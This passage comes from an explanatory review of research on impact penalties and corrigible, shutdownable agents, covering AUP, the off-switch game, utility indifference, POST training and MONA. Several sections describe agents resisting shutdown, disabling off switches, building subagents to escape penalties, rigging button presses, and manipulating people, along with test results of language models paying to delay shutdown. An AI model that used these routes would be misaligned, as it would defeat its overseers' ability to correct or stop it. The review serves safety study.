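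Returning to this baseline also brings back offsetting, unless the designers keep rewarding the agent after it finishes its task. Lindner and colleagues observe that these continued rewards give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that makes the agent both close the door and leave the rescued vase alone. A solution would have to separate the consequences of completing the task from the side effects of how the agent completes it.

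Doing nothing may not be safe. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent judged against this baseline would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the spill changes nothing compared with the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would then have to define safe default behaviour anew for every kind of task.

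### How strong the penalty should be

The penalty measures how much an action changes, and large changes aren't always bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ fixes this. They add that an agent should capture carbon dioxide if it finds a free way to do so, but the penalty would discourage this. Well-chosen auxiliary goals can let AUP distinguish good changes from bad ones, but choosing them is another version of the original problem of writing a good reward function.

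In chaotic environments, almost any action changes the details of what happens later. If the auxiliary goals are sensitive to those details, the agent incurs a large penalty for doing anything. A high λ then stops the agent from acting, while a low λ fails to prevent real damage. Designers commonly start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't conservative enough. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer lowering λ in fixed steps goes straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. In SafeLife, agents worked well when λ rose to 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values.

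Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is working. They also replace the attainable values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalise actions that these overseers score differently from a safe default. If α is the rate of violations that people will tolerate, and $\ell_t$ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, the update is

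$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where η is a step size. With α = 5%, one violation raises λ as much as 19 safe steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations settles at or below α, even in an adversarial environment, and in tests on coding tasks and text-based games the rates came close to the targets. The proof requires a default action that really is safe, and someone has to notice each violation. A limit on the average rate is also of little use against an action that needs to happen only once, such as disabling an off switch for good.

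Another way to avoid choosing λ is to rank the penalty above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a term similar to AUP's. Task reward then affects only the choice between actions that are equally good by every higher-ranked standard.

A patient agent is particularly hard to deter with a weighted penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised only once for gaining power, but may benefit for as long as it runs. In the worked example, the drastic action carries a penalty of 0.47. Suppose it also added 0.01 to the task reward on every later step, without further penalties. The discounted total of that extra reward would be only 0.09 at γ = 0.9, but about 2.5 at γ = 0.996, and the agent would then take the action. The theorems about long-run average reward concern patient agents of this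 kind.

The denominator in the original formula also reduces the penalty for gradual gains. An agent that raises all its attainable values tenfold in one step incurs a penalty of 9λ. If it takes many tiny steps instead, each gain is divided by a larger total than the last, and the penalties add up to only about 2.3λ (λ ln 10). The SafeLife formula has no denominator, so it doesn't have this problem.

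### A subagent that holds the power

AUP penalises changes in what *the agent* can achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can get around such penalties by building another machine to hold the power instead.

Suppose our agent has attainable values of 4, 5 and 6 and could build a subagent ten times as capable. If the subagent would help with any goal, the agent's attainable values would rise to 40, 50 and 60, and the penalty would be 9λ. But the agent can instead build a subagent that pursues only the original task reward. If its presence would still make some auxiliary goal easier or harder for the agent, the subagent can compensate, for example by obstructing the agent, until the values are exactly 4, 5 and 6 again. The agent then does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, while the subagent maximises the task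 reward, also without a penalty.

The agent could be penalised during construction, since a half-built machine is a powerful tool that the agent could still turn to other purposes. To avoid this, Armstrong proposes that the agent work out the subagent's behaviour first and then build the machine around it, so that no general-purpose helper ever exists. He argues in an *Appendix* that this also works when the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, although matching the values may then be harder, especially if the world is changing.

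Relative reachability is less exposed to this problem. It penalises the agent for losing access to states, so a subagent that permanently smashed all the vases would still trigger the penalty. But it doesn't penalise gains in access, so the subagent can acquire any amount of power as long as it leaves the agent's own options open.

The designers could try to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own. They would need a rule that distinguishes a subagent from a thermostat, a hired contractor or a program the agent wrote as part of its job, and nobody has a reliable one. They could also rely on the agent being unable to build such a machine, as was true in the gridworlds and SafeLife, but that protection disappears as agents become more capable. Armstrong's plan requires an agent that can design another machine and predict its effects precisely, which is also the kind of agent whose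 power people would most want to limit.

The objection applies to POWER too, because POWER measures what one agent can achieve from its own position. An agent that wants coffee made, for example, has no reason to care whether it makes the coffee itself. If it hands everything over to a machine with the same goal and then sits idle, it has not gained any power by this measure, but the result for the people around it is the same as if it had.

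## Agents designed to accept shutdown or look less far ahead

Attainable utility preservation leaves the agent with a reason to gain power and adds a penalty to outweigh that reason. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubt that penalties are the right approach. They compare them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They argue that an agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for kinds of deception the penalty doesn't cover, so it would be better to build an agent with no reason to look for them. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its creators' attempts to correct it or turn it off.

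The coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it takes its reward function as given, can rank any two outcomes, ranks being off below making coffee, values later rewards, and values its own options but no one else's. Each of the following designs changes one of these properties.

### Uncertainty about the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that works for a human but isn't sure what she wants. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to her if the robot takes it and 0 if the robot is off.

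Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which:

| What the robot does | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | **6** |

Waiting beats acting by 4, the average loss the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot is still an optimal agent, but it no longer treats its own estimate of the goal as final.

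The robot gains by waiting for the human because her choice carries information about the payoff. Uncertainty alone would not make it wait. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure of its reward function behaves as if it had the average one, so here it would act, with an average payoff of 2. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1.

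This advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will bypass a human who is right 94% of the time. Bypassing the human is sensible in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, but dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and in the group's simulations the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

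Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result depends on programmers having written the robot's uncertainty correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot think the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the action whatever the human says. In half of these cases she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she could gain from the cases that go well.

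An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to shutdown commands, the human can ask for the safe alternative and switch the robot off if it does something else, and she then averages 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid situations where she could give the command. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of code, not on a complete and correct model of what people might want.

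The human may also lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with a program that deletes files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0:

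| Human's system | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the program only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only with the newer one. The human then knows that a question means the newer program, and the average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly rational human and an assistant that shares her goal can do best when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

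If the assistant could tell her which program it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information, or giving the assistant a limited way to communicate, makes the assistant wait less often.

### Indifference to shutdown

Designers could instead make shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as continuing, but a fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates a car factory whose controller earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it earns −2 for each petrol car and can switch to electric ones. The controller can also give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press when each electric car was worth 1.5 and for an earlier one when each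 was worth 2.5. It stopped lobbying only when each was worth exactly 2.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it, so that it would have no motive to seize the detonator. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. $U_N$ is its normal utility function and $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down. The combined function is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

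$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

If the coffee robot expects 8.1 from continuing to run and $U_S$ gives it 1 for shutting down properly, the correction is 7.1, so the robot expects 8.1 whether or not somebody presses the button. If it finds a better coffee machine and its prospects improve to 9, the correction rises to 8. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press the button. It won't give up any utility just to change the probability of a press.

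For the same reason, the robot won't give up any reward to keep its off switch working. Suppose it could save itself trouble worth 0.1 by building a helper that ignores the button. This might score −1,000 under $U_S$, but the correction would then rise to 1,008.2, and the robot would expect 8.2 whether or not anyone pressed the button, so it builds the helper. Carey finds a similar weakness in a simple version of indifference, where the agent dismantles its button if it has even a slight use for the parts.

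The other defect is that the agent can gain by making sure the button is pressed after bad luck. Suppose $U_N$ gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction guarantees the same amount after a press. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that can't reach its own button might similarly do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

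Holtman later proved that a modified design meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including that any agents built by the original agent also obey shutdown commands. The proof assumes that nothing in the agent's universe is strong enough to break the safety layer. The requirements may also be insufficient, since Holtman reports a case where an agent satisfies them all but is less corrigible than people would want.

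*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown an agent's final goal, with useful work only a means to it. An agent that escaped human control would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had dangerous abilities. The main worry is that the agent could manipulate or threaten people until they shut it down. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

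### No preference about when shutdown comes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a set of theorems about shutdown in 2024. Unlike the shutdown-avoidance theorem of Turner and colleagues, they don't count reward functions. Thorstad restates one of them, which makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
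- It prefers higher chances of things it likes more.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent chooses whichever action leads to the prospects it prefers. If it prefers its prospects with the shutdown button disabled, it will disable the button.

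Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that theorems of this kind also assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that violate this assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a coffee robot might prefer making two cups to one before an early shutdown, and twenty cups to ten before a late one, but have no preference between any early shutdown and any late one.

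Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference by behaviour. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, whereas it always chooses an option it prefers. Lacking a preference here can't mean valuing the two options equally. If the robot valued ten cups and a late shutdown exactly as much as an early shutdown with either one cup or two, it would have to value one cup and two cups equally.

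Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Suppose two options, *X* and *Y*, can lead to the same finite set *L* of trajectory lengths. For each option, the agent works out a sum, which for *X* is

$$N(X) = \sum_{l\in L} u_l(X),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of *X* given that shutdown comes after length *l*. It chooses the option with the larger sum. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. In the following example, the robot would have to spend some effort to disable its switch:

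| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 2 | 6 | 4 | **8** |
| Disable the switch | 10% | 1 | 5 | **4.6** | 6 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because the extra time is worth the effort, but a Neutrality+ agent doesn't, because the effort would leave it worse off for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment.

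The rule protects the switch only if tampering would leave the robot worse off. If the robot could reuse the switch's parts and gain a little at both lengths, it would dismantle the switch, as Carey's indifferent agent did. If tampering didn't change the sums, the rule wouldn't forbid it. The robot also won't use any resources to avoid an accident that would end its work early, if the accident counts as a shutdown, which makes the robot less useful.

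### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents, called DReST. The agent repeatedly faces the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It can't remember its earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

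where λ is between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the largest total the agent could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run on its first two attempts earns 0.9 times the basic reward if it chooses it again, and about 1.11 times if it switches. Since it can't remember what it chose, it can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as possible.

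Those first agents learned in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of new designs. They scored neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between lengths (with two lengths, the maximum score is 1) and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected at the length it chose. Agents trained with either of two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were 11% or 18% more useful, depending on the algorithm, than agents trained only to collect coins, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting to the training grids.

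This measure of usefulness ignores what the agent loses by choosing a short run. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses the delay button. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses it collects 4, yet both have a usefulness of 1.

The latest results, in a later write-up also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, come from two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about short and long runs. They then tested whether the models would pay to make a later shutdown more likely, which the training prompts had not covered:

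| Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995, 0.487 | 0.789, 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620, 0.297 | 0.418, 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4%, 0.6% | 53.0%, 0% |

Training roughly halved the probability that the models would accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and control tests suggest that Qwen had learned something close to the intended rule. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length, was nearly indifferent when it had no effect on the score, and was weakly opposed when it lowered the score. Llama overgeneralised and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. If their answers were sampled, these models would still accept a lower score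 to influence shutdown in more than a fifth of cases, whereas a neutral agent would never do so. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about what a capable agent would do during a long task.

One of the researchers concedes, in a comment on the results, that POST doesn't guarantee anything about subagents. An agent would build one if that looked useful enough at every trajectory length. He expects a POST agent to mostly make copies of itself, which would also be neutral. He also expects that it wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing, so people could notice and intervene.

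### Short horizons

An agent that resists shutdown often gives up some reward now to gain more later. Suppose that disabling the switch lowers the immediate reward by 1 and raises the reward on every later step by 0.5. With discount factor γ, the later gains are worth 0.5γ/(1−γ), which is 4.5 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5 at γ = 0.5. The agent disables the switch only if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0, it is also no longer true that most reward functions favour running in the six-state coffee world.

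A low discount factor γ doesn't help if the agent loses no reward by disabling the switch, or gains reward immediately. A low γ also makes the agent bad at tasks that take many steps, including most of the jobs people would want an advanced agent to do.

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to avoid this loss by relying on an overseer's foresight. In training, the agent receives $r^I + r^A$ for each action, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't reinforce earlier actions.

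Suppose an agent first chooses a strict or a lax examiner and then does some work, which the strict examiner would score 6 and the lax one 9. Ordinary training with γ near 1 reinforces choosing the lax examiner because that leads to a higher score. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for its choice of examiner is the overseer's approval. If she rates choosing the strict examiner 6 and choosing the lax one 1, the agent learns to choose the strict one, even if she never works out how the agent could have exploited the lax one.

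*MONA* presents this as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a series of steps that its designers didn't intend. The paper tests the method in two language-model environments with two steps each and a longer gridworld task about tampering with a sensor. The agent can still exploit mistakes in the immediate reward or the approval within a single step, but this kind of hacking should be easier to fix. The method also gives the agent no reason to learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, since these would earn no extra approval.

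An agent trained with MONA may miss a good plan if the early steps look pointless to the overseer. It may also learn to acquire resources if the overseer thinks they would be useful. MONA removes one source of power-seeking but relies on the overseer not to reintroduce it. As with any training method, the network may also learn a goal that differs from its reward, including a long-term one.

### Making human power the goal

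Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that has no task reward and instead maximises people's power. It uses a model of the world that includes how people would behave if they had various goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* sets out the calculation. The robot first estimates how well each person could achieve each possible goal. It combines these estimates across goals to measure each person's power, then combines the results across people, and finally across future times and possible futures. The maximisation is soft, meaning that the robot favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one.

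In one example, a person and a robot share a drinks machine. The person is certain to get whichever of coffee or tea she chooses if she controls the machine, but can get only coffee if the robot sets it to coffee. A robot that values her power therefore leaves her in control, and it doesn't need to know which drink she prefers.

Heitzig and Potham analysed several simple situations and ran a learning experiment in a gridworld. They expect a robot of this kind to be corrigible and to ask for confirmation before it changes anything irreversibly. They also admit it might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, and sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power.

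The robot's refusal to pause is another case of instrumental convergence. If the robot does a lot to help people achieve their goals, switching it off reduces their power as the robot measures it, so the robot has a reason to stay on. It may be wrong about that loss of power if its model of people has errors that favour staying on, or if it counts the wrong goals. The switchboard example showed how a poor choice of goals can make useless options look like power.

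### The designs compared

Cullen and colleagues observe that many proposals for shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current agents. The evidence for these five designs varies accordingly:

| Design | Premise it denies | Evidence | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the goal | The agent takes its goal as given | Proofs for a single decision with a rational human; counterexamples with faulty code or private information | An agent that is too uncertain asks or stops when it should act |
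| Indifference to shutdown | Being off is worth less than running | Proofs and counterexamples in a three-step model; Holtman's proofs and simulations | Little in normal operation, but the basic version won't maintain its off switch |
| POST | The agent can rank any two outcomes | A proof of Neutrality+; tests in small grids and on two small language models | It won't choose a longer run to get more done, or pay to avoid accidents that end its work |
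| Short horizons with approval | The agent acts for the sake of later rewards | Experiments in two two-step language-model environments and a longer gridworld task | It may miss plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Human power as the goal | The agent wants options for itself | Analyses of simple situations and a gridworld experiment | It does a particular task only if this increases people's power |
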